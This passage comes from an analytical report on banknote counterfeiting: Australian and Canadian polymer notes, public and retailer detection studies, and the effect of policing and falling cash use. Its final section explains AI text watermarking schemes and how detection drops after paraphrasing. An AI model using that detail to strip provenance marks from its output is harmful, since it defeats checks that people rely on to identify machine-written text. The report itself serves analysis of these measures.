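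These conditions appear to be getting worse. The Reserve Bank noted a modest increase in the threat at the end of 2024/25, along with more counterfeiting of polymer notes in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Border Force's *Counterfeit crackdown* (2026) reports 700 detections of counterfeit currency in air cargo and international mail in the year to June 2026, up from 13 the year before. Their face value was $6.1 million, ten times that of the fakes found in circulation in 2024/25. One importer in Queensland accounted for about a third of that value.

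Mitchell (2026) points out in *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia* that official ppm figures exclude such seizures. The increase may partly reflect better searches, and nobody knows how many packages got through. The Border Force believes the fakes are improving, but it also tells people to look for words such as "prop", which a careful forger would not print. It does not report which series the imported notes imitate, so the seizures are a reason to worry about supply but do not show that forgers have mastered the new features.

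### How long the first series lasted

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Banknotes* (2014) reported that the first polymer series had been in use for around 20 years, while many countries upgrade their notes every seven to ten years. It described this long life as a direct benefit of investing in polymer. Two years later, the bank's *New Banknotes* (2016) credited polymer with keeping counterfeiting relatively low over the same 20 years. Australia did have less counterfeiting than many other countries, but its rate was back above the 1996 level well before the 20 years ended.

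The time it took to return to that level is a better measure of what the upgrade achieved. The rate first returned to about 16 ppm in 2010/11, then fell sharply after arrests. It rose to about 17 ppm in 2013 and stayed at or above 16 ppm until 2018. The first polymer series therefore brought some 14 to 17 years of lower counterfeiting, interrupted by the outbreak of 2001–02. The Reserve Bank had already judged in 2007, after 11 years, that the notes needed replacing.

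These estimates assume that counterfeiting would have stayed at 16 ppm if Australia had kept paper notes. It might well have risen much higher, as it did in Canada. In that case, polymer was still preventing a lot of counterfeiting after 2013, even though the rate was higher than in 1996.

Fakes of Canadian and British polymer notes multiplied sooner, five to eight years after the first notes came out. The difference probably has more to do with timing than with design. Australia's notes had been in use for more than a decade before cheap equipment made plastic fakes common, whereas Canada and Britain introduced theirs afterwards. Counterfeiters can use the same equipment on Australia's second series, so the first series' 14 to 17 years are probably a poor guide to how long the second's protection will last.

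The Reserve Bank estimated in 2018 that the second series would cost about $37 million. Fakes found in circulation in 2016 had a face value of $1.8 million. At that rate, ending counterfeiting completely would take about 20 years to save $37 million, which is longer than the first series kept the counterfeiting rate down. As with Canada's switch to polymer, the financial case depends on preventing an outbreak much larger than any Australia has recently had.

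## Checking by the public, shops, sorting machines and copiers

Forgers of Australia's first polymer series could omit several security features and still spend their notes, because cashiers seldom looked for those features. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (De Heij, 2010) quotes the Bank of England's remark that security features "are only as good as the authentication checks made on these notes". De Heij worked at De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, which has surveyed the public about its banknotes since 1983 and has run experiments on how well people spot fakes.

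### What the public notices

Most people hardly check their banknotes. In a regular survey for the Reserve Bank of Australia, over half of respondents said they rarely or never do. They did not expect to receive a fake and trusted the system to remove any that appeared. These attitudes stayed fairly constant from 2014 to 2021, although Australia's counterfeiting rate peaked and then fell by two thirds in that time. In a Dutch survey, 70 per cent said they had not deliberately checked a note in five years.

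It is reasonable for people to rarely check their banknotes. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2010) calculated that, with fewer than one counterfeit per million notes, someone who receives 250 notes a year in change would get a fake about once every 4,000 years. De Heij thinks the public will spend at most six seconds checking a note. At six seconds a note, that person would spend about 1,700 hours checking for every fake received. Even at Judson's best estimate for the United States, one fake for every 80,000 genuine notes, the checking would take about 133 hours per fake.

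People who do look often don't know what they should see. Dutch surveys found that 69 per cent of the public knew that euro notes have a paper watermark, but only 6 per cent knew what it shows. Thirty-nine per cent thought of the hologram, and 2 per cent thought of the colour-changing number.

The European Central Bank tried to compensate for this ignorance in its designs. It consulted the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who advised putting a face in the paper watermark because people notice flaws in faces more easily than in buildings, according to Quartz's *Neuroscientists helped design Europe's new €50* (2017). The bank used the face of Europa. It rejected his more radical proposal, a blank white note with a hologram in the middle, which would have left people only the hologram to look at.

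Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2020), in *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, measured how well people do when they try. They used 40 genuine €20 and €50 notes and 20 fakes, each of which had fooled at least one person in real life. In one experiment, 63 members of the public and 14 central bank specialists judged pictures of the notes on a screen. In another, 30 members of the public and 10 specialists handled the notes, with or without a blindfold. The researchers scored them with a standard measure of the ability to tell two things apart:

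d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine notes called fake)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, and the researchers treated 1.25 as reasonably good.

The same team ran a harder test in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (2021). They took pictures of genuine notes and replaced a single feature with one from a fake. A panel of 422 Dutch people saw each picture for one second, while 66 psychology students could look for as long as they liked.

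The table gives scores for non-specialists. The last column shows the share of notes they would judge correctly if they were equally likely to misjudge a fake and a genuine note.

| Task | Time | d′ | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a note | 0.5 seconds | 0.86 | 67% |
| Real note, touch only | About 1 second | 0.58 | 61% |
| Real note, sight and touch | About 1 second | 1.8 | 82% |
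| Real note, sight and touch | Up to 10 seconds | 2.4 | 88% |
| Picture with one fake feature, public | 1 second | 0.39 | 58% |
| Picture with one fake feature, students | No limit | 1.73 | 81% |

People who only saw pictures of the notes did not do reliably better with ten seconds than with half a second, but people who could touch the notes did better with more time. The experiments don't show how people would perform in a shop, where they are not looking for fakes. A third of the notes in the first study were fake, and the researchers had told participants to expect a considerable number. People are worse at finding rare things. In an earlier study of visual search that van der Horst and colleagues cite, observers were more than four times as likely to miss a target when 1 per cent of the images contained one as when half did. A redesign that makes fakes rarer may therefore make the remaining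 ones harder to notice.

False alarms are the other difficulty. At the best score in the table, a person who makes both kinds of error equally often would reject 12 per cent of genuine notes. If one note in 80,000 is fake, that person would reject about 10,000 genuine notes for every fake caught. Cashiers avoid this by rejecting a note only when they are fairly sure, so they miss more fakes than you would expect from the table.

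People make more of these mistakes when they don't know the real features. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2021) corrected a rumour in Christchurch that a note is fake if its printing comes off when scraped with a coin. People were refusing and damaging genuine notes, and accusing honest customers of passing counterfeits.

Warning people about counterfeits has mixed effects. In a 2021 study, van der Horst and colleagues told participants before each round that a third, half or two thirds of the notes would be fake, although the true share was always half. Participants who expected more fakes caught more of them, but they also rejected more genuine notes. The panel did not get measurably better overall at telling the two apart, though the students did. The researchers also raised the idea of central banks circulating counterfeits and rewarding people who report them. This would give people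 practice at finding fakes, but the researchers acknowledged that it raises legal questions.

### Shops

De Heij argued that central banks should pay more attention to shops. A retailer receives about 120 notes a day, while a member of the public gets one or two. But a cashier's check has to take less than two seconds and avoid an argument with the customer. In a field study by the Dutch central bank, most cashiers decided whether to accept a note within three seconds and without a device. When researchers posing as customers paid with altered genuine notes in 30 shops, about half of the retailers checked them by touch.

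If one note in 80,000 is fake, a cashier who takes two seconds to check each note will spend 44 hours checking for every fake. Judson's figure includes notes that people keep as savings. If only a fifth of notes are used for payments, as Reid reports for pounds, euros and Australian dollars, and nearly all fakes are among them, the time falls to about nine hours. Nine hours of wages is still more than the $20 lost by accepting a fake $20 note. This calculation understates the benefit of checking, because a shop that never checked would attract forgers. But it helps explain why a feature that a cashier can feel while putting the note in the till is more useful than one that requires a separate inspection.

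It also helps explain why people accept so many bad fakes. Most American counterfeits of the $20 and smaller notes barely imitate the security features, and Judson concludes that minimal vigilance would virtually rule out losses for American consumers. About 350,000 fake euro notes turn up each year. Somebody accepted each one, although van der Horst (2022), in *Factors affecting the probability of detecting a counterfeit banknote*, describes them as seldom good.

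Some shops don't act when they detect a counterfeit. According to Judson, certain American retailers can identify counterfeits but have policies against confronting customers, because they would rather lose the value of a note than risk violence or lose future business from bystanders. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2023) likewise encourages staff to turn away people with fake cash only if nobody's safety is at risk. At these shops, a better security feature may help staff recognise a fake but not prevent the loss. Murdoch and Laurie recommended that notes allow a check the customer can't see, because openly checking a note can be insulting.

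Ultraviolet lamps are fast and need little skill, but forgers can prepare for them. De Heij found euro counterfeits whose ultraviolet features looked as good as or better than those on genuine notes. A cashier who trusted the lamp alone would accept them. De Heij wanted more reliable automatic devices and a replacement for the ultraviolet features.

Private sellers have even less protection. The Reserve Bank of Australia noticed that more people were using counterfeits to buy phones and bicycles through online marketplaces. These sales accounted for only 1.4 per cent of detected fakes, but the seller usually received more fake notes at once than a shop would.

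### Sorting machines

Sorting machines inspect every note they receive, however rare fakes are, and they find most British counterfeits. American investigators believe that fakes rarely survive more than a couple of transactions. Shops hand smaller notes back out as change, so these take longer to reach a machine. Reid points out that a fake may deceive several people in that time and still count only once in the statistics.

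Sorting machines catch a fake only after the forger has spent it, so they can't prevent the loss. If the shop passes the fake to a customer, who spends it elsewhere, both recover their money and the last holder bears the loss. Quicker sorting therefore changes who bears the loss but not the amount lost on each fake. The shop that first accepted the fake becomes more likely to bear the loss, which gives it more reason to check, as in Quercioli and Smith's model.

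Sorting also keeps fakes out of cash machines. During a spate of counterfeiting in Christchurch, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2019) reported that shops' back offices and the banking system had caught the fakes that cashiers accepted, so cash machines were not affected. Some payment terminals also test notes. Clubs NZ's *Increase in fraudulent notes* (2024) advised staff who were unsure about a note to ask the customer to put it in the terminal, which would reject a fake. The terminal then checks the note before the sale, in time to prevent a loss.

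The reliability of these machines may make people less careful. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggests that many Australians don't check their notes partly because they trust the system to remove counterfeits. But a bank's machine can only catch counterfeits that reach the bank, so it doesn't protect someone whom a forger pays directly.

### Does using less cash make people worse at spotting fakes?

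The Reserve Bank of Australia warned in 2022 that people who use less cash may become less familiar with security features, making fakes easier to pass. Reid makes a similar argument about Britain. If they are right, counterfeiting could rise in a country even if its notes were no easier to copy than before.

New Zealand seems to be an example. In 2010 it had just under one counterfeit per million notes. Police recorded 146 counterfeiting incidents in 2022 and another 80 in the first four months of 2023, according to 1News' *Counterfeit cash on the rise in New Zealand* (2023), so the monthly average rose from 12 to 20. Clubs NZ passed on a report of more fakes in December 2024, particularly of the $50. New Zealand Police's *Police warn of fake banknotes* (2026) describes further reports of fake $50 and $100 notes. The police figures count incidents rather than fakes per million notes, so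 they can't show how far the rate has risen since 2010.

New Zealand Police's *Can you spot a fake banknote?* (2023) says the fakes easily failed a check by look, feel and tilt. Adrian Orr, then governor of the Reserve Bank, joked that some looked as if someone had made them with cling film and colouring pens. People passing fakes also looked for busy shops and staff less familiar with cash. This fits the idea that cashiers were failing to recognise features they should have known.

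This does not show that people had become worse at spotting fakes. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Retailers reminded to train cash handlers on fake note detection* (2022) blamed complacency, which can arise simply because fakes are rare. New Zealanders also had two series to recognise, because the notes issued in 2015 and 2016 were slow to replace the older ones. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2025) reports that over 80 per cent of adults still use cash sometimes, although only 8 per cent rely on it.

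A few forgers can also account for much of a small country's increase. Williams (2024), in *Thames at centre of counterfeit cash investigation*, reported 15 incidents in a local cluster, more than the monthly average for all of New Zealand in 2022. The country's counterfeiting rate had changed sharply before, falling from three per million to one in the year to June 2012 (Central Banking, *RBNZ bulletin reports growth in currency, fall in counterfeits*). Public familiarity with banknotes can't have changed that quickly.

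Better detection can raise the figures too. Counterfeits in the Philippines rose from 12.2 to 13.2 per million notes in 2024, and the central bank attributed this partly to bank staff getting better at recognising fakes, according to BusinessWorld. In New Zealand, the Reserve Bank's sorting found twice as many fakes as people reported directly to police, according to the NZ Herald, so police figures can rise simply because more people report the fakes they find.

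The Dutch experiments give the familiarity theory little support. In the 2021 study, people who had handled cash at work did no better than anyone else. In the earlier study, however, central bank specialists did much better than the public, so training may matter more than everyday use. Repeating a recognition test over several years, with people who use different amounts of cash, would test the familiarity theory more directly than counting fakes.

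### Copiers and image software

Copiers can block a counterfeit before anyone has to recognise it. The EURion constellation is a pattern of small circles on banknotes, and a colour photocopier that detects it will not copy the note. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn identified the pattern in 2002. Dennett uses it as his model for marking AI output.

Central banks responded to the further problem of home scanners and inkjet printers with a second system, this one for image software. Murdoch and Laurie call it the Counterfeit Detection System. The company Digimarc produced it for a group of central banks that works to deter counterfeiting, and the public learned of it in January 2004. By then it was in products including Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software. Digimarc supplied the code for free but did not reveal how it worked, even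 to the companies that used it.

Murdoch and Laurie tested whether the software worked by detecting the EURion constellation. They found that an image could trigger the software without the constellation, and that the constellation alone did not trigger it. The software must therefore respond to other parts of a note's design. In *Software detection of banknote images*, Murdoch (2006) also describes EURion and the software as separate systems, with the software arriving later.

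Both systems need manufacturers to co-operate. A European proposal, open for consultation until December 2003, would have required any product that could capture or process images for counterfeiting to include deterrence technology. Murdoch and Laurie asked how far such a rule would reach, since general-purpose software can process images too, and how it would allow for legal copies of banknotes. They also noted that secret code can't be combined with some open-source programs. They thought gaps in coverage might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiting.

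Neither Murdoch and Laurie nor Murdoch's later summary gives any measurement of how much the two systems reduced counterfeiting. The National Research Council rated features of American notes, from the paper to the magnetic ink, by how well they deter copying with digital equipment, but it did not rate either system.

Indirect evidence shows that the systems have not stopped copying on ordinary equipment. By 2004 nearly all passed American $20 fakes outside the Colombian class were digitally printed, and low-quality fakes in Judson's 2023 figures typically came from inkjet printers or copiers. Most of the euro fakes in van der Horst and colleagues' 2020 experiments were also simple copies. There might have been many more without the blocks, but nobody counts the people who try to copy a note, see a warning and give up. Dennett argued that the system works because defeating it costs more than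 nearly any forger would gain, but the continuing supply of simple copies makes that hard to believe.

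## What policing and the decline of cash contributed

Central banks rarely credit their new notes alone when counterfeiting falls. The Bank of Canada attributed the Canadian decline of 2005 and 2006 mainly to the Journey notes and policing, but also mentioned stricter courts and more careful retailers. The Reserve Bank of Australia attributed most of the fall there between 2015 and 2019 to police closing several large operations. Counterfeiting could also have fallen because people use less cash, or because criminals can make more money from payment card fraud.

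### A few large operations

Australia's counterfeiting rate rose by 63 per cent in 2014/15. Of the 37,134 fakes found that year, 33,292 were $50 notes. The Reserve Bank of Australia traced part of the rise to a single production source. By 2018 the yearly total had fallen to about 24,000. The Bank's *A Counterfeit Story* (2020) reports that the largest source on record in Australia made more than 32,000 fakes. Closing one or two operations of that size could account for the whole drop.

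*A Counterfeit Story* follows a smaller operation from start to finish. Four of its fakes turned up in January 2017, 28 in February, 200 in March and 1,200 in August, when police in Sydney arrested a married couple. Most of the fakes got past shop staff, and cash-transport companies found more than half of them. Police seized enough material to make about 17,500 more. If the couple had passed all of those in one year, they would have added about 11 ppm to a national rate of roughly 15. Instead the numbers declined, although the Reserve Bank was still receiving about 50 of these fakes a month three years later.

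The Reserve Bank of Australia found that most fakes from a large operation turn up within a few months of the first one, and it gives the police much of the credit. But police tend to make arrests when an operation is busiest, so some of the decline that follows might have happened anyway. Testing the bank's explanation would require comparing these operations with ones that police did not close.

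Regional figures are better evidence because every Australian state uses the same notes, so a new design can't easily explain a rise or fall in one state alone. Counterfeiting in Western Australia spiked, then dropped after police shut down a large source there at the end of 2017. In 2020 and 2021, about half of all Australian fakes turned up in Victoria, mainly because of one counterfeiting operation. Over the same period, counterfeiting declined in New South Wales, where police had stopped several forgers.

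A simple calculation shows how much a few producers can move a national rate. Suppose a country has 1.6 billion notes, about as many as Australia had in 2018, and each large operation passes 10,000 fakes in a single year. Each one then adds about 6 ppm. If an average of two operations start each year, independently of each other, the probability of n operations in a given year is:

P(n) = e⁻² × 2ⁿ ÷ n!

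There would be no large operations in about one year in seven, and four or more in another one in seven. They would therefore add nothing in some years and 25 ppm or more in others, even if the notes, the police and the public never changed. If 2,000 amateurs passed ten fakes each instead, the yearly total would have the same average but would typically differ from it by only about 2 per cent. So when a few producers make most of the fakes, a fall over two or three years is weak evidence that a redesign worked.

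The design of the notes can cause this concentration. If amateurs can't copy a note, only well-equipped groups will forge it, and police have fewer targets to find. In that case the redesign and the arrests make each other more effective, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

Some police successes don't appear in the counterfeiting rate. In 2018 and 2019 officers intercepted 550,000 fake Australian notes at the border, with a face value of just over $45 million. They were poor copies, but if criminals had passed only 5 per cent of them, those 27,500 fakes would have exceeded the number Australia found in all of 2018.

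### Police teams and courts in Canada

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007) describes several cases large enough to affect national figures. An investigation in British Columbia in 2003 and 2004 linked more than 115 people to about $2.3 million in fakes, roughly a fifth of the national total for 2004. In June 2006 police closed a Toronto operation responsible for more than $9 million in fakes.

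Arrests did not always stop the counterfeiting. Many suspects from the British Columbia case found new suppliers or started printing their own notes, and some moved to other provinces. Members of a Winnipeg group set up again in a new place each time they got bail. Fakes stopped appearing in the city only after police arrested the ringleader in 2005.

The specialised police teams cannot account for roughly the first third of the fall in Canadian counterfeiting, because it happened before they existed. The rate fell from 470 ppm in 2004 to 326 in 2005, and to 45 in 2009. The RCMP established the teams in Montréal, Toronto and Vancouver in 2006. Earlier arrests may have contributed to the initial drop.

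The Bank of Canada also tried to influence sentencing. It gave prosecutors information about earlier sentences and an affidavit on the harm counterfeiting does, which they increasingly used with success. In Quercioli and Smith's model, harsher sentences should reduce counterfeiting, but none of these accounts measures whether they did.

Prison interrupts a counterfeiter's production, but individual cases show that punishment does not deter everyone. The Sydney printer spent a fake while on bail. He later received four years and seven months in prison, with parole possible after two years and nine months. A Vancouver forger who pleaded guilty told the authorities of plans to resume counterfeiting after prison. These cases can't show how many people the penalties discouraged, because those people never appear in police files.

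### Notes that nobody spends

Hoarding lowers the number of fakes per million notes in circulation (ppm) without making shops any less likely to receive one. Suppose people use 300 million notes for payments and keep 700 million at home, and 20,000 fakes turn up in a year. The rate is 20 ppm. If the number kept at home grows to 1.7 billion while spending and forgery stay the same, the rate falls to 10 ppm, but a cashier is just as likely to receive a fake as before.

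Reid proposes replacing the usual denominator with the number of notes used in transactions:

transaction ppm = fakes found in a year ÷ (spendable notes × share used for payments) × 1,000,000

For Britain in 2023, Reid counts 116,000 fakes and just over 4.6 billion notes, which gives the usual rate of 25 ppm. About 395 million of those notes were old paper ones that were no longer legal tender, leaving 4.2 billion. The Bank of England estimates that people use 20 to 25 per cent of its notes for payments. If the share is 20 per cent, the rate is:

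116,000 ÷ (4,205 million × 0.20) × 1,000,000 = 138 ppm

With a share of 25 per cent, the rate is 110 ppm. The Bank's current count for 2023 is higher, at 126,000 fakes, which would raise the range to 120–150 ppm.

This is a better measure of the risk to someone who accepts cash, but it adds no information about a redesign's effect unless the payment share changes. If the share stays at 20 per cent, the new rate is always five times the old one, and both fall by the same percentage. The measure therefore needs a new estimate of the share each year, and those estimates are imprecise. The Reserve Bank of Australia's four methods put the Australian share at between 9 and 26 per cent. The country's expected rate of 6 ppm for 2024/25 could therefore correspond to between 23 and 67 ppm of the notes people spend.

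Reid suggests estimating the amount of cash used for transactions from cash machine withdrawals. Central banks could track withdrawals every year, but some people hoard the notes they withdraw, and shops hand out other notes again as change.

### How much could falling cash use explain?

Fewer cash payments also give forgers fewer chances to pass a fake, which should reduce both the number of fakes and the rate. The Australian figures strongly support this. The 2016 column is from the Reserve Bank of Australia. The latest count is an estimate based on the rate of 6 ppm that the bank expects once late reports arrive, and the latest cash share is from Johnson's *Reserve Bank of Australia report reveals a third of Aussies would face*.

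| | 2016 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes per million notes | 22 | about 6 | −73% |
| Fakes found | about 31,700 | about 12,000 | −62% |
| Share of payments made in cash | 37% | 15% (2025) | −59% |

The rate fell by more than the number of fakes because there were more genuine notes. Without that growth, the rate would have fallen to about 8 ppm instead of 6, so hoarding explains only a small part of the improvement. But cash's share of payments fell almost as much as the number of fakes did. If Australians made the same total number of payments in both years, forgers passed nearly as many fakes per cash payment in 2024/25 as in 2016. If the total grew, cash payments fell by less than 59 per cent, and other causes explain more of the decline in fakes.

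The decline of cash explains the timing of counterfeiting less well. Counterfeiting rose to its 2015 peak while cash use was already falling quickly. More recently, cash's share of payments rose from 13 per cent in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2025, as Johnson reports, yet the counterfeiting rate fell from 9 ppm in 2021 to about 6 ppm in 2024/25. Cash use clearly limits forgers' opportunities, but something else must have determined how many of those opportunities they took.

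### What the lockdowns revealed

The pandemic cut cash spending abruptly, and at different times in different places. Mann and Roche, the Reserve Bank staff who estimated the effect of Australia's new notes, used these differences to measure the effect of lockdowns on counterfeiting. Their equation was:

counterfeits = δ × lockdown + β × cash lodgements + state effect + year effect + error

Each of the 192 observations covers one state or territory in one month between 2020 and 2022. The lockdown variable is 1 if the state was in lockdown for at least ten days that month and 0 otherwise. The state effect replaces the denomination effect in the saturation equation and controls for lasting differences between states, such as crime rates.

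Lockdown was associated with 104 fewer counterfeits a month, with a standard error of 32 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 41 to 167. Each extra billion dollars of cash deposited at depots was associated with 99 more counterfeits. The lockdown result held when Mann and Roche let the year effect differ between states, used the logarithm of cash deposits, or replaced cash deposits with retail sales.

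The regression estimates that a lockdown in one state reduced detections there by 104 a month. The Reserve Bank of Australia summarises this as a reduction of around 7 per cent, which makes the effect sound smaller than it was, because it compares 104 with the national total of about 1,400 a month (17,000 fakes in 2021). The same reduction would be about 15 per cent of the monthly number in Victoria, which had about half of all detections, nearly 60 per cent in an average state or territory, and more than the entire count in the smallest ones. A model of percentage changes would have suited such unequal states better.

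The estimate of 104 also excludes any reduction that came from people depositing less cash during lockdowns, because the equation holds cash lodgements constant. On the other hand, some fakes may only have turned up later, when businesses reopened and banked their takings. Early data showed a partial recovery in counterfeiting after restrictions eased in late 2021.

The same pattern appears across countries. In 2020 counterfeiting fell more in countries with many days of strict lockdown, such as Canada and Britain, while it rose in Denmark and Switzerland, which had few restrictions. Forgers evidently depend on busy shops, so a redesign that coincides with a sharp fall in shopping, as Britain's polymer £20 did, will look more effective than it was.

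### Did forgers move to card fraud?

Judson compares American losses of $12 billion from credit card fraud in 2021 with $102 million from passed counterfeits in 2023. The comparison suggests that criminals can make more money from card fraud, but it does not show that any switched to it from counterfeiting. The value of counterfeits passed in the United States more than doubled between 2000 and 2023, so forgers there did not abandon banknotes.

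In Australia, too, card and cheque fraud cost far more than counterfeiting, about $650 million in 2017/18 compared with less than $2 million. But people spend far more by card than in cash, and much card fraud needs no forged object. Forged cheques are a closer comparison. They cost $1.8 million in 2015/16, about the same as fake banknotes, but Australians used cheques for perhaps 0.2 per cent of payments and cash for 37 per cent. Forgery therefore cost about 200 times as much per cheque payment as per cash payment. Some of the difference arises because cheques are usually for larger sums, but notes still seem to have been the harder target.

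The best case for displacement comes from Canada. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police reported that counterfeiting fell from $13 million in 2004 to $4 million in 2007, while card fraud rose sharply to almost $400 million a year. The Bank of Canada's figure for passed notes in 2006 was higher, at $6.7 million. The RCMP concluded that card fraud had drawn organised criminals away from banknotes. In Edmonton, counterfeiting halved after 2005 as criminals appeared to move into card fraud, though the large Toronto operation engaged in both crimes.

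The totals don't show whether better notes pushed forgers into card fraud or card fraud drew them away from counterfeiting. Even if every dollar no longer lost to counterfeits had become card fraud, it would account for only about 2 per cent of the $400 million. Card fraud could therefore have grown for other reasons and still attracted enough forgers to end most counterfeiting. The RCMP also gave reasons forgers might have wanted to leave counterfeiting, including police pressure and notes that had become too hard for hobbyists to copy. If better notes pushed forgers into card fraud, the redesign did reduce counterfeiting, but the public gained less than the banknote figures suggest.

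Some forgers may have moved to other kinds of money. The RCMP suspected that less skilled forgers were copying American notes because the new Canadian notes were too difficult. High-quality fakes of the $1 and $2 coins also appeared in Quebec in September 2006. Both changes would be hard to explain if criminals had stopped copying Canadian notes only because card fraud was more profitable.

The introduction of chip cards helps test whether criminals move between card fraud and counterfeiting, because it made card fraud harder without changing the banknotes. In 2007 the RCMP warned that the new cards might push criminals back to counterfeiting. Canada's counterfeiting rate instead fell from 133 ppm in July 2007 to 45 in 2009, although fakes of the striped $100 began to spread in 2008. This is only weak evidence against large-scale movement between the two crimes, since chip cards arrived gradually.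 Records of what convicted forgers did next would be more informative, especially if researchers compared places where chip cards arrived at different times.

### What is left for design

Policing, falling cash use and card fraud affect forgers of old and new notes alike, so they can't easily explain why forgers prefer the older notes. Canadian hobbyists kept copying the Birds of Canada series, first issued in 1986, and the early Journey notes without the stripe, while organised groups made most of the striped fakes. In Australia, the counterfeiting rate for the old notes in 2024/25 was 55 times the rate for the new ones.

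That ratio exaggerates how many fakes the new design prevents, because forgers can still copy the old one. If the old notes disappeared, some forgers would give up and others would learn to copy the new ones, as they did with Britain's polymer £10.

Better note design probably contributed more to the fall in counterfeiting in Canada after 2004 than in Australia after 2015. Canadians still paid cash for 63 per cent of purchases under $25 when the RCMP wrote its report, so a collapse in cash use can't explain the Canadian fall. The RCMP also credited the striped notes with driving out hobbyists, who are too scattered for police to have stopped most of them. The RCMP's claim is somewhat too strong, since Winnipeg police were reporting more amateurs at the time. In Australia, the new design explains at most about 29 per cent of the fall in fake $50 notes, according to Mann and Roche's saturation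 estimate. Policing and the decline in cash use could plausibly explain the rest.

Policing may also partly explain why good fakes of Australia's new notes are scarce, since the arrests of skilled forgers made fakes of the old notes worse too. Comparing fakes of both series from the same year avoids this problem. In 2024/25, fakes of the new series were still worse on average, so the forgers still at large either found the new features harder to imitate or had not yet seriously tried.

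## How AI-generated content is marked and how the marks are read

AI companies mark their output in two main ways. They put an AI watermark into the words, pixels or sound, or they attach provenance metadata, a signed record of where a file came from. People need software to read either kind of mark, whereas anyone can check a banknote by holding it up to the light. For most AI watermarks, the software also needs a key that the company keeps secret.

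### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence the pick.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the first widely studied method. The software uses the key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens, and the model then picks the next token as usual. Because the lists depend on the previous token, the watermark doesn't favour the same words throughout a text. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

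Unmarked text also contains some green tokens by chance. To judge whether a text has too many, the software calculates:

z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T × g × (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and g is the share that would be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary is green for each one. Chance alone would produce about 50 green tokens. If the software finds 80, then z is 30 ÷ √37.5, or about 4.9. Under the normal curve, unmarked text would score this high less than once in a million times. But the curve is an approximation, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that it understates the risk of a false alarm. An exact calculation gives about one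 in 450,000, which is still strong evidence.

Longer texts give stronger evidence. If 40 per cent of tokens are green, as in this example, z is 2.4 for a 50-token passage and 9.8 for an 800-token passage.

Watermarking also works only where the model has more than one good word to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". After "2 + 2 =" there is usually only one good answer, so the key cannot affect the choice.

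### What companies use now

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can make its writing worse if the watermark is strong. Other methods leave the probabilities unchanged and use the key, instead of a random number, to choose each word. Anthropic traces this idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Google's SynthID-Text belongs to this second family and has marked text from the Gemini chatbot since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude models released since 2 August 2026, when European marking rules took effect. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October.

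To choose each token, SynthID-Text draws several candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens, usually four, give each candidate a random-looking score. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match, and the final winner is added to the text. To check a text, the software recalculates the scores and tests whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

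A simplified tournament with two candidates shows why this leaves a trace. If each candidate is equally likely to score 0 or 1, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. Tokens in unmarked text score 1 only half the time. If both candidates are the same token, however, they share a score, so the winner also scores 1 only half the time and the watermark leaves no trace.

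The tournament doesn't make any word more likely overall, because each candidate has the same chance of getting the higher score. This guarantee applies to a single response, but with a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested how watermarking affects quality by adding the public version of SynthID-Text to two open-weight models. On 500 prompts, the watermark changed the prose no more than a new random starting point did. On programming problems, it lowered the share of correct answers by 3.1 percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, which shows how little room there was for the key to change the code.

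### How often software finds the mark

Testers usually set a cut-off that should wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, then measure how many marked ones the software finds. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain on psychology texts, the software found about 80 per cent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95 per cent of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words), as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics.

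Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39 per cent of SynthID-Text passages that were 200 tokens long and 56 to 59 per cent of those that were 400 tokens long. Their software did barely better than guessing on code. The two teams used different models and texts, so these figures don't show that textGrain is twice as good.

Nearly every method works with enough text. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) detected 97.8 per cent of SynthID-Text passages at 1,000 tokens using the average score, and all of them using a detector trained to recognise the watermark. They also detected 99.9 per cent of passages marked with textGrain, OpenAI's method, although they had to rebuild it from its technical report. Watermark detection therefore works much better on essays than on social media posts.

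### Editing, and whether newer methods survive it better

Detection of textGrain fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed. The drop was so large partly because a token's score depends on both the token itself and the preceding tokens that the software combines with the key. If edits change a quarter of tokens at random, a green-list score that uses one preceding token has a 0.75², or 56 per cent, chance of surviving. SynthID-Text and textGrain use four preceding tokens, so a score has only a 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, chance.

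A z of 4.9 before the edits would fall to about 2.8 with one preceding token and 1.2 with four. The usual cut-off is about 2.3, so the software would probably still flag the first text but miss the second.

*SAMark* (2026) introduces a watermark designed to survive the rewriting of whole paragraphs and compares it with older methods on the same tests. The paper gives three detection scores for each method, and the table shows the lowest one on a 100-point scale.

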